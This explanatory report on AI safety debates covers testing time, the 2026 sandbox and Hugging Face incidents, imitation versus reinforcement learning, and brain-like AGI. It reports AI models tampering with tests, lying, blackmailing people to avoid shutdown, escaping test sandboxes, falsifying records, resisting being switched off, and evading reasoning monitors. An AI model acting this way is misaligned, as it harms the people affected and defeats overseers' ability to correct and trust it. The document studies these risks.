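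Companies must also decide which results would be bad enough to require stronger safeguards. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each model, then makes a judgment without saying which results would have changed it. In one exercise on biological threats, graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken them 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the next danger threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but doubts that this method would show in advance when a model was about to cross the threshold.

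### How long do testers get?

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said they found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

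Automation can save testers a lot of time when they know what to look for. It helps less with dangers nobody has thought of, which people may discover only after using a model for weeks.

Outside testers sometimes get more than a few days. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2 on September 23, almost seven weeks before the model's release. It relied on access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR judged the model substantially better than its predecessor on tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Testing an early version gives a developer more time to fix problems, but the results may not apply to the finished model.

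Testers also have little time to study one model before the next replaces it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 is dated June 9, and the one for Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, 84 days later. Another 69 days later, Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR's review of Anthropic's July models took almost four months to appear, longer than either gap.

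The summer's incidents also interrupted testing. AISI stopped its riskiest security tests after Mythos 5 acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. AISI was ready to resume most of its work around October 1. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

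More time before release wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. When a model could do harm during testing, developers need to make the test itself safe before they begin. A rule that only lengthened the time between testing and release wouldn't address this danger.

### Was speed the cause?

The immediate causes of the incidents were ordinary mistakes that people make at any pace, such as impossible tasks, a faulty connection and too much internet access. Haste may make such mistakes more likely, but none of the published investigations measured its effect, and nobody built the same models more slowly for comparison.

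The fall in sandbox violations is evidence against the simplest version of the argument about speed. Violations fell between June and November 2026, when Anthropic's models were, by METR's estimate, improving about twice as fast as before. But the incidents had given developers a strong reason to work on this fault, and developers may not find the next one as quickly. The incidents also left Anthropic less certain about how its models behave. In September, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low."

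Models might have learned to recognize tests even if progress had been slower, since the skill seems to come with greater general ability. But slower progress would have given researchers more time to find a remedy before the next model arrived. The evidence about testing time is more direct, because a developer that releases models more often has less time to study each one, unless it starts testing earlier or studies several at once. If the GPT-4 tester was right, a test lasting only a few days would have missed some of that model's dangerous capabilities.

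Comparing companies doesn't settle the matter either, because developers differ in training methods, staff and computing power as well as speed. Investigators could learn more by asking whether employees skipped a check or ignored a warning to meet a deadline. Wijk and colleagues investigated what the agents did and why, so their report doesn't show whether this happened at OpenAI.

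## Is an AI that learns from human text easier to control than one that learns from reward?

The models in the 2026 incidents had learned from both human text and reward. Some researchers think that imitation gives an AI something like human norms and that reinforcement learning gradually erodes them. If they are right, the safety margin depends on how developers train their models as well as how fast they work.

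### Where an AI's abilities come from

An AI that carries out a successful plan has to pick useful actions out of countless useless ones. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; "ASI" is artificial superintelligence), Byrnes argues that only two explanations for this work in practice. The AI may have learned to imitate people, so it does what a skilled person would do. Or it may have searched for actions that achieve its goals, which come from the rewards it received in training.

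*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why a language model that imitates human text also picks up human norms. When the next letter in a text is "a", pre-training makes the model more likely to write "a" there itself, so it copies what it observes without any desire to do so. People, by contrast, copy one another only when they want to. Someone who sees Ahmed waiting in line for ice cream learns where to get ice cream, but won't join the line unless they already want some. Similarly, people are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it than if someone they despise does.

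In most human writing, a person who acts kindly isn't secretly planning a betrayal, so a model that imitates kind people will mostly stay kind when the situation changes. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in tendency. It strengthens whatever behavior gets more reward, so a norm survives only if following it increases reward or at least doesn't reduce it. Byrnes expects a powerful AI trained this way to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying."

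Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that language models have an advantage for alignment over agents trained from scratch in games, which had seemed the likely route to AGI a few years earlier. Such agents would have pursued simple scores, such as winning or surviving. Developers would have had to write an objective that reflected human values and teach the agents how people think and what they care about. Language models already know a great deal about this, and they don't start out pursuing goals of their own. Leike wrote before the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced today's reasoning models.

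Byrnes thinks the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what developers reward. Suppose that after pre-training, 57% of a model's behavior is sincerely kind, 3% is kind only until betrayal would pay off, and 40% is rude or incoherent. Rewarding the answers that people like removes the rude and incoherent behavior, but false kindness looks the same as sincere kindness, so the ratio of sincere to treacherous behavior stays at 19 to 1, and the model ends up 95% sincere and 5% treacherous. Rewarding success at difficult tasks can change that ratio, because lying and cheating sometimes help.

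### How much comes from human text?

Byrnes attributes 99% of a current language model's competent behavior to imitation. As a partly made-up example, he imagines asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof and guesses its chance of success at each stage of training. We can measure what each stage contributes in bits, where one bit doubles the chance of success:

bits = log₂(chance after the stage ÷ chance before it)

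| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | none |
| Pre-training on text | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 30% | 4.9 |

Pre-training supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, which is 95% rather than 99%. This share depends heavily on the chance before training. If that chance were 10⁻²⁵⁰, as it might be for a much longer proof, and the later stages still supplied the same number of bits, pre-training would supply 99%.

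If Byrnes's guesses are roughly right, most of the bits go into producing sensible mathematics instead of random characters, and reinforcement learning then favors some of the patterns the model already has rather than building the ability from nothing. But the last 8 bits multiply the chance of success by 300, which turns a model that almost always fails into a useful one. Training that raised some form of cheating from 0.1% of attempts to 30% would also add only 8 bits, and pre-training would still account for 95% of the total. We therefore can't infer a model's aims from this kind of count.

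Byrnes accepts that imitation may stop being the main source of a model's ability if developers scale up reinforcement learning enough, and says people should then worry more about deception. Developers have already scaled it up heavily. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pre-training, before the emphasis shifted to reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months the company's gains came only from later training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model that used more computing power after pre-training than during it.

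Nobody outside the largest companies knows how they divide their computing power between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the public data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. Research on small models gives some idea of which split would be efficient. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared ways to split fixed computing budgets and found that, for a tiny model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a theoretical model and finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first but later falls, and that pre-training should get the largest share.

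Even exact figures would not show how much each stage affects behavior. Byrnes believes that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to generate attempts and changes the weights relatively little. But a small change to the weights may make a rare behavior common.

### How rewards go wrong

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes automated tests. The model gets the same reward whether it writes code that works or replaces the tests with ones that always pass.

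Training on reward can quickly make rare cheating common. Suppose a model writes honest code in 99 of every 100 attempts, and a fifth of that code passes the tests. In the other attempt it tampers with the tests, which always works. Tampering then makes up 1% of all attempts but nearly 5% of the rewarded ones. If the developer trains the model to repeat whatever earned a reward, and its honest coding doesn't improve, tampering will rise to about 5% of attempts after one round of training, 20% after two and 56% after three. It would rise faster on harder tasks, reaching about 34% after a single round if only one honest attempt in 50 passed.

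Developers can fix the tests once they notice the cheating. They also train models to behave well in general, and Pachocki describes two ways of doing this.

One way is to make good behavior part of what reinforcement learning rewards. Another AI usually checks the model's actions against written principles, and the model earns reward for following them. Pachocki says this can work very well in the average case but depends on which situations the training covers. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people, as they had been trained to, but still broke into computer systems.

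The other way draws on what the model has learned from human text. Developers give it texts that encourage good values, such as the stories about well-behaved AIs that Anthropic used, or steer it toward the best of the characters it has learned to imitate. But later training can undo the effect. If a model gets enough reward for achieving very hard goals, it can learn to use its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

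A model could therefore keep expressing norms it learned by imitation even as they lose their influence on its actions. That would be a problem for anyone supervising the model by reading its reasoning.

### Can people rely on a model's written reasoning?

Models that learned from human text also tend to reason in human language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this helps with oversight. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. To reason for longer, it must write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses scratch paper. People can usually understand these notes because the model learned to write from human text.

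If developers reward only the final answer, these notes can be very revealing. Models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw. An automatic monitor can look for such statements and block the action or alert a person. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe dangers, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, would probably require long reasoning that the model couldn't do without notes.

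They nevertheless called this opportunity "fragile", for several reasons:

- With more reinforcement learning, the notes may drift away from ordinary language, because training favors notes that lead to correct answers whether or not people can read them. *o1 is a bad idea* had already raised this objection to OpenAI's first reasoning model.
- Developers may reward reasoning that is short or inoffensive, so the notes no longer reflect how the model reached its decision.
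- Developers may use a monitor to find and fix the loopholes in their training tasks. Over several rounds of training, the cheating that remains will tend to be the kind the monitor misses.
- New designs may reason in strings of numbers inside the network, leaving nothing for people to read.

Harmless-looking notes are also weak evidence of safety when a task is easy enough for the model to do without them.

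OpenAI relies mainly on this kind of monitoring to check whether its alignment training works. When it released an early version of o1, it hid the reasoning from users, mainly so that nobody would press the company to make the reasoning look better. Pachocki gives several reasons why the method is becoming less reliable. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning down.

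Better pre-training makes the contrast between imitation and reward less clear. Learning from human text makes a model's notes readable, but it can also make the model capable enough to work without them.

Developers may be able to slow this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write more informative reasoning made their behavior easier to predict, even in models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. It's not clear whether the improvement would last if the models were trained further or tried to evade the monitor. Monitoring a model's reasoning also can't help if the reasoning adds nothing to what people could learn from the user's request.

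### Should AI learn from experience instead?

Some researchers want AI to depend much less on human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that developers have used up most of the best human data, and that imitation can't produce discoveries people have yet to make. Silver helped create AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematical AI that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof-checking program. They also point out that an AI trained only on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and would have needed experiments to find a better explanation.

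Silver and Sutton want an AI's rewards to depend on the results of its actions. At present, an expert often judges an AI's advice before anyone has tried it, so the AI can't learn a strategy that experts underrate. A health assistant could instead earn its reward from changes in the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The user would choose the goal and report how satisfied they were, and the system would use both to adjust how much each measurement counts.

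Silver and Sutton admit that people would have fewer chances to intervene when an AI pursues long-term goals on its own, and that its reasoning might be harder to understand. But they also expect some safety benefits. The AI could notice that it was upsetting people and change course, and its users could correct a bad reward step by step. Learning from the physical world would also take time, since even a drug designed by AI needs trials, and this might slow self-improvement. The delay would be smaller for AI research, where most experiments run on computers. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue these ideas at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was about $1 billion, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

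Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will learn mostly from experience but rejects the plan for keeping it safe. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that a capable AI could exploit any of the proposed rewards. To raise the user's step count, it could attach the step counter to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. If the reward included the user's satisfaction, the AI could pressure the user to report more satisfaction. Changing how the measurements are combined wouldn't help if every combination led to dangerous behavior.

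Correcting rewards step by step works well today. If an AI playing a boat-racing game collects points by going in circles, programmers can stop it and change the scoring. But Byrnes expects this to fail once an AI can plan well enough to anticipate a correction. It would treat the correction as an obstacle to its goal, and might behave well until nobody could switch it off. Rewarding only short-term results would weaken its motive to resist correction, but would also remove its ability to make long-term plans, which is much of what Silver and Sutton hope to gain.

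The disagreement depends largely on whether an AI's bad aims would become apparent while people could still correct them. Byrnes accepts that there might be warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but fears that developers would train these away and assume they had solved the problem. Developers would be more likely to find the cause if they had time to study each failure before training a stronger model.

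### Human faults and better rewards

Imitation also has dangers, because people lie, cheat and threaten one another, and language models learn from accounts of this as well as from fiction. Byrnes cites death threats from an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a sign that models don't always generalize from human text as a person would. Even a perfect imitator might be unsafe. Few people have ever had the power of an AI that can run as thousands of copies, so ordinary human decency is limited evidence of how an imitator would use it.

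According to Byrnes, reinforcement learning makes models more competent but somewhat less honest. He thinks developers can reduce this loss of honesty by removing loopholes from their training tasks, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it. In a discussion of his reply to Silver and Sutton, he predicted that companies would soon correct the dishonesty of models like OpenAI's o3, because they could penalize flagrant lying just as they rewarded correct answers.

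Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) gives evidence that this happened. Early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to tamper with tests, o3 often lied, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was worried enough to write a memo about it inside Anthropic. But later models behaved better while developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning. Anthropic measures this with an AI auditor that puts a model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI grades the result. Claude models improved considerably on this measure between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time. Adding a fairly simple set of training data nearly eliminated blackmail and similar behavior.

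These results count against the idea that more reinforcement learning always makes a model worse. Pachocki likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Leike published the post in January 2026, half a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and earlier progress did not prevent the serious misbehavior involved in that attack. In March, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) concluded that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

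Leike also warns that alignment is still in "easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. Many current methods depend on this, including writing training examples and checking the auditor's reports. Models that are easy to steer can also be steered the wrong way, and Leike thinks it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable.

Byrnes thinks imitation can't solve the problem in the long run. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from human text, he expects them to fall short of superintelligence and a more dangerous kind of AI to reach it instead. If developers use reward to take language models far beyond human knowledge, he expects the influence of human text to fade. One commenter objected that a model built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even as reinforcement learning extended its abilities,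 just as people can pursue ambitious plans without becoming ruthless. The commenter argued the optimists' side partly for the sake of debate, and expected that in practice developers would probably create ruthless AI by accident unless they were very skilled or very lucky.

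## Would an AI that learns as people do be easier to control?

Byrnes expects a more dangerous kind of AI, brain-like AGI, to overtake language models. According to *What's the problem*, the first post in his series on brain-like AGI safety, researchers might copy the brain's main learning principles from neuroscience or reinvent them. The resulting AI wouldn't have to simulate neurons, have a body or be conscious, and it might not want anything that people want. But other researchers expect an AI that learns like a person to be easier to understand and teach than a language model.

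"Human-like learning" covers several features that developers could adopt separately. People learn new skills from few examples and keep learning all their lives. Inborn drives such as hunger, curiosity and the wish to be liked determine what they find rewarding. They also grow up among other people, who teach them how to behave. Byrnes expects that developers will, by default, build an AI that learns as quickly and continually as a person but has drives unlike any person's.

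### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence to look for a better way of learning. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt. Evolution may explain part of this, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and coordination. But they didn't need mathematics or programming, which people also learn from far less material than AI does. Sutskever concludes that people have a better learning method, and expects AI to match it in 5 to 20 years.

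An AI that learns as people do might be easier to align. Sutskever suggests that alignment is difficult partly because AI generalizes unreliably, which makes its grasp of human values fragile. If AI could draw the right lesson from a few examples, it might also learn values more reliably, but Sutskever says nobody knows yet whether it would.

It would also know very little at first. Sutskever compares it to a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. The company would release it gradually, so people could see what it was like before it became highly skilled.

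But tests at release would reveal little about what a fast learner could do a few months later. Patel pointed out that copies of the AI could learn different jobs and then merge what they had learned, which people can't do. A thousand copies working for six months would gain 500 years of experience between them. The combined system might become superintelligent even if no copy did AI research. Sutskever would like to cap the power of the strongest systems but isn't sure how.

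Sutskever wants these systems to care about all sentient life. He thinks this might be easier than making them care about people alone, because the AI would be sentient itself. He believes people feel empathy because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, which is efficient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this goal might not keep people in control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best goal, and added that people might dislike the results if an extremely powerful AI single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal.

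Byrnes disputes this account of empathy in *Foom & Doom 2*. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking and still kill them. If understanding others doesn't by itself make anyone care about them, developers would have to build caring into the AI.

### Judging AGI by people and animals

*Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that people should expect no more of AGI than they do of well-behaved people and trained animals. Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, defines bounded alignment as behavior that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects. Minai argues that perfect alignment is impossible because the abilities that make an agent useful also make it risky. Even a robot waiter would need to set some of its own goals and make its own plans to handle surprises without asking for instructions, and an agent that can do this can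 also deceive and disobey.

Minai compares today's alignment training to civilizing an adult raised by wolves. Developers first build a capable model from huge amounts of data, then teach it manners, so its good behavior is only superficial. Minai would instead teach values from the start, in stages, as people do with children. A child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult, and people house-train a puppy before its behavior becomes too complex. Minai would also make AGI more like an animal in its design and drives, so that people and AGI could understand each other better.

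Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who studies continual learning, makes a similar case in the University of Rochester's *How artificial general intelligence could learn like a human*. He thinks ideas from child development could fix many of AI's current faults. He also thinks guardrails shouldn't be the last step, "otherwise we can unleash a monster."

Behaving as well as people do is a low standard for an AGI that may act far more often than any person. If an AGI behaved acceptably 99.99% of the time and its copies took a million actions a day, 100 of those actions would be unacceptable. A person who behaves badly also has limited power and can usually act in only one place.

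In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave a different reason to favor brain-inspired designs. They suggested that an opaque AI might improve itself more slowly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

A design can be riskier in every kind of takeoff and still be safer overall if it makes a fast takeoff less likely. Suppose people lose control of a clear design in 10% of slow takeoffs and 50% of fast ones, and lose control of an opaque design in 20% of slow takeoffs and 60% of fast ones. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 60% with the clear design and 20% with the opaque one, the total risk is 34% for the clear design and 28% for the opaque one. But if the opaque design's chance of a fast takeoff were 40%, its total risk would be 36%, higher than the clear design's.

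The argument has become weaker since 2014 because today's language models, the main alternative to a brain-inspired design, are also opaque, so a brain-inspired design would have less of an advantage. Byrnes also expects brain-like AGI to consist of learning rules that people write as ordinary code, and perhaps trillions of connections that it learns from experience. Such an AI might improve the code without understanding the connections, but its overseers would need to understand them to know its goals.

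### Where kindness comes from

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex. Early in life its outputs are random, and experience gradually makes them useful. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely determine its wiring, and it sends the learning subsystem signals that act as rewards.

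According to Byrnes, squirrels and people have broadly similar learning subsystems but learn different things because their steering subsystems reward different things. A squirrel's might reward burying nuts in the fall, while a person's might reward high social status. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this account "a remarkable synthesis" of the research, though it is still a theory of how the brain works.

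Byrnes sorts the drives that a steering subsystem could contain into three groups:

| Kind of drive | Examples | Do people have it? | Would brain-like AGI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for general intelligence | Curiosity, and perhaps attention to people and language | Yes | Yes |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, fear of spiders | Usually | Only if developers learn how the drive works and include it |
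| Drives unlike any animal's | Increasing a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes, by default |

The table puts compassion among the optional drives because some people manage without it. Byrnes has known a few high-functioning sociopaths, who understood the world and other people well but seemed to lack some of the usual social instincts. Byrnes expects developers to leave out any part of the brain that AGI doesn't need. People born without a sense of smell can be highly intelligent, so developers needn't reproduce that sense, and the same reasoning could lead them to leave out compassion.

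A language model picks up human norms by imitating text, but a brain-like AGI could read the same text and learn how kind people behave without wanting to be kind.

### The reward function nobody knows how to write

Programmers would have to write a reward function, the part of the code that determines what the AGI finds rewarding. *Foom & Doom 2* says nobody knows how to write one without producing an AGI that tries to kill everyone.

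One difficulty is that the code can't refer directly to ideas the AGI has yet to learn. A programmer can easily reward a signal from a sugar sensor, but can't do the same for friendship, because no sensor detects it. Sutskever told Patel that evolution faced the same problem, and that it's a mystery how evolution solved it. Genes could connect a smell sensor to the brain's reward system, but people also care about their standing in society, which the brain can recognize only after a lot of processing.

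Sutskever considered whether genes might reward activity at a fixed location in the brain, but rejected the idea. Some people lose half their brain to surgery in childhood, and all the usual regions develop in the remaining half. A reward tied to one location should then fail in people who lost the half containing it.

A programmer could instead reward something measurable that usually accompanies good behavior, but the AGI might find a way to earn the reward without behaving well. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes recalls the story of a Soviet shoe factory that earned bonuses for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. Giving a person a button that rewards the AGI for good behavior wouldn't solve the problem either, because the AGI might torture the person until they pressed it.

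A more intelligent AGI would understand what its makers had meant, but might not care. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens tell people that they created humanity but made a mistake, because people were supposed to eat their own children. The aliens offer to correct the gene responsible. People would understand what the aliens had intended, but would refuse even if the aliens could prove their story.

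Developers could train another AI to recognize good and bad behavior, and use its judgments to reward a brain-like AGI. They already do something similar with language models, but Byrnes says it works there because they apply it gently to a model that is already capable. A brain-like AGI would have to learn nearly everything it does from reward, so the training would need to be much stronger, and the AGI would find behavior that the judge wrongly approved of.

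Byrnes thinks part of the answer may be to reward what the AGI is thinking as well as what it does. A reward that depends only on visible behavior can't distinguish an AGI that avoids doing harm from one that avoids getting caught. Byrnes thinks human compassion depends partly on a person's thoughts. A program that reads an AGI's internal states could influence its reward, although he expects many such plans to fail.

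Byrnes is nonetheless more hopeful than some other pessimists. Evolution could shape human behavior only indirectly, by selecting genes that build drives, whereas programmers could choose an AGI's drives directly. Byrnes guesses that the genome specifies compassion and respect for norms in the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. *Reward Function Design* argues that human social instincts seem to prove that a reward function can produce something other than a ruthless seeker of power. But nobody has written that code, and *We need a field of Reward Function Design* says that most people who apply neuroscience to AI study how the brain learns from rewards, while almost none study the brain's reward function.

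### Should developers build in goals or a conscience?

In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two ways to make brain-like AGI safe. To build a controlled AGI, developers would choose a goal, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and use the reward function and other tools to make the AGI pursue it. To build a social-instinct AGI, they would figure out how human social instincts work, improve them if possible, and install them in the AGI. They wouldn't know exactly what the AGI would want, but they would trust the instincts that shaped its wants.

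No controlled AGI exists in nature, so it may be impossible to build one. The alternative, an AGI with humanlike social instincts, has a precedent in people, whose instincts lead them to behave altruistically at least some of the time. Byrnes believes that separate circuits produce compassion for friends and pleasure in others' misfortune, so developers might be able to improve on people by strengthening the first and removing the second, though this might have side effects.

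A social-instinct AGI would still differ from people in many ways. It probably wouldn't grow up in a human body or community, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a person has real ones. Nobody knows how greater intelligence would affect its motives. Byrnes contrasts two brilliant people, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who seems to have been a good person, and the physicist William Shockley, whom Byrnes detests. Developers therefore couldn't assume that the AGI would behave like a decent person. They would need a detailed understanding of how instincts and experience combine to produce human morality, which nobody has.

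Even an AGI with good human instincts might not obey people. Its conscience might lead it to refuse to let them switch it off if it thought they were making a terrible mistake. People might also hesitate to switch off an AGI that seemed to have feelings, and Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would be conscious.

Competition could undermine either approach. Controls that keep people involved slow an AGI down, so companies would be tempted to loosen them one at a time. Companies would also be tempted to replace generous AGIs with ruthless ones. Byrnes recommends studying both approaches because developers could combine them, for instance by giving a controlled AGI social instincts in case the controls fail.

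### Why a good upbringing isn't enough

Even if people learn morality as children, an AGI raised in a loving family would need suitable drives to do the same. Children respond to love and discipline because of the drives they were born with. A rock wouldn't learn human values from such an upbringing, and Byrnes notes that when people have tried it with wolves and chimpanzees, someone has often been severely injured.

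Byrnes and Minai disagree less than they seem to, because Minai also wants AGI to have inborn traits that make it easier to teach. But Minai's paper leaves open which useful values developers could build in and how, a problem Byrnes considers unsolved.

Continual learning also makes an AGI's upbringing less important. Parents can often shape a child's behavior at home, but after years in a distant city, the grown child may settle into habits that suit them better. Byrnes thinks developers should assume by default that an AGI's behavior after a long time in the real world will depend on its drives and that world rather than on its training environment.

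Byrnes adds that this is too simple. People from very different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and extreme neglect in childhood does lasting damage. An AGI might also act on its early desires before it outgrew them, or edit its own code to make them permanent. A good upbringing could therefore help, but only after developers had solved the problem of its drives.

### The disagreement with Dileep George

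Dileep George works on AI and neuroscience. He co-founded Numenta and Vicarious, two companies that studied brain-inspired AI, and joined DeepMind in 2022. He and Byrnes both doubt that language models will lead to the most powerful AI. George compares language models to airships, which were successful in the early 1900s but lost out to the Wright brothers' very different approach. Both also suspect that a single learning method, used throughout the cortex, is the key to AGI.

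George wants to discover that method. In an interview, George said that people would notice problems and adapt as AI developed, and hoped to keep strong AI as a tool and not a successor. Byrnes, in a reply to the interview, wants researchers to find out how to give an AGI good motives before discovering the method.

Byrnes couldn't recall George ever discussing an AGI's motives, so the reply answers several arguments that George might make:

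- **Developers could leave motives out.** Byrnes answers that an AI has to want something before it will explore, notice its own confusion or carry out a long plan. With a reward that is always zero, a learning program such as DeepMind's MuZero would just act at random.
- **Good motives might develop naturally with intelligence, while bad ones come from older parts of the brain.** But in rodents, small groups of cells in the hypothalamus are central to both aggression and care for the young. Good motives need their own machinery too.
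- **Nobody would use an AGI that didn't care about people.** Byrnes thinks companies could make a lot of money from one while it waited for a chance to rebel, just as slaveholders profited from people who secretly hated them.
- **The solution may become obvious once researchers understand the cortex.** Byrnes doubts this because the drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

On whether people would adapt along the way, Byrnes points out that they have long known about pandemics and climate change without solving either problem. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly continued its large program. Developers' response to the incidents of summer 2026 gives George's view some support, since Anthropic's models soon broke out of test environments much less often. But Anthropic already had methods for training language models to behave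 better. If Byrnes is right, developers of brain-like AGI would have no comparable methods.

The order of discoveries may therefore matter as much as their speed. Enrico Fermi worked out how to control a nuclear chain reaction before he started building the first reactor. A slow path to brain-like AGI would do little for safety if researchers spent all the extra time on the cortex.

### A test describes the system as it was

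A language model's weights stay the same after release, so test results for those weights continue to apply. Brain-like AGI would keep changing as it worked. *Foom & Doom 2* warns that even if the AGI has good intentions at one moment, "it becomes a different AGI as you run it." It might think of new options or come to understand its situation differently. Minai likewise warns that continual learning could erase any "factory settings" for good behavior.

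Continual learning also makes supervision harder. Some researchers hope that a weaker but trustworthy AI could supervise a stronger one by checking a small sample of its decisions, such as 0.1%. Byrnes imagines that the stronger AI has spent six months working out the strategy and organization of a new company. Each of its decisions would depend on what it had learned in that time. If it decided to drop a supplier, the supervisor couldn't tell whether this was sensible, foolish or part of a harmful plan without learning most of the same things. Checking even 0.1% of the decisions could therefore take nearly as much work as repeating the whole project.

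The supervisor could learn those things too, but then it would also change, and its makers would have less reason to trust it.

Byrnes may be too pessimistic about supervision. Company boards and auditors use records and explanations to oversee managers who know far more about the business than they do. An AI could keep better records than any manager. But good records are less helpful if the AI wants to deceive its supervisor, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records in July 2026.

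There could also be more systems to test. If a thousand companies each used a copy that learned on the job, there would soon be a thousand different systems, and a good test result for one wouldn't guarantee that the others were safe.

### Does safe behavior survive further learning?

Nobody can test brain-like AGI yet, but researchers have studied language models and agents that change after their safety training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that learn from their own experience. In one experiment, a coding agent solved programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without these notes. The notes made it much less likely to refuse, even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

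In another experiment, a program reorganized the steps an AI system followed to write code, keeping the changes that improved its performance. The final version made three attempts at each task and chose one. It tended to choose the most detailed attempt, which for harmful requests was often the most harmful. The researchers tried to repair both systems with extra instructions, telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, and telling this system to consider safety when choosing.

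| System | Response to harmful requests | At first | After adapting | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with notes | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent with notes | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| System with reorganized steps | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| System with reorganized steps | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The repairs restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals in each case.

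Researchers ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behavior remained stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe, so a tester who examined it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted a customer an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

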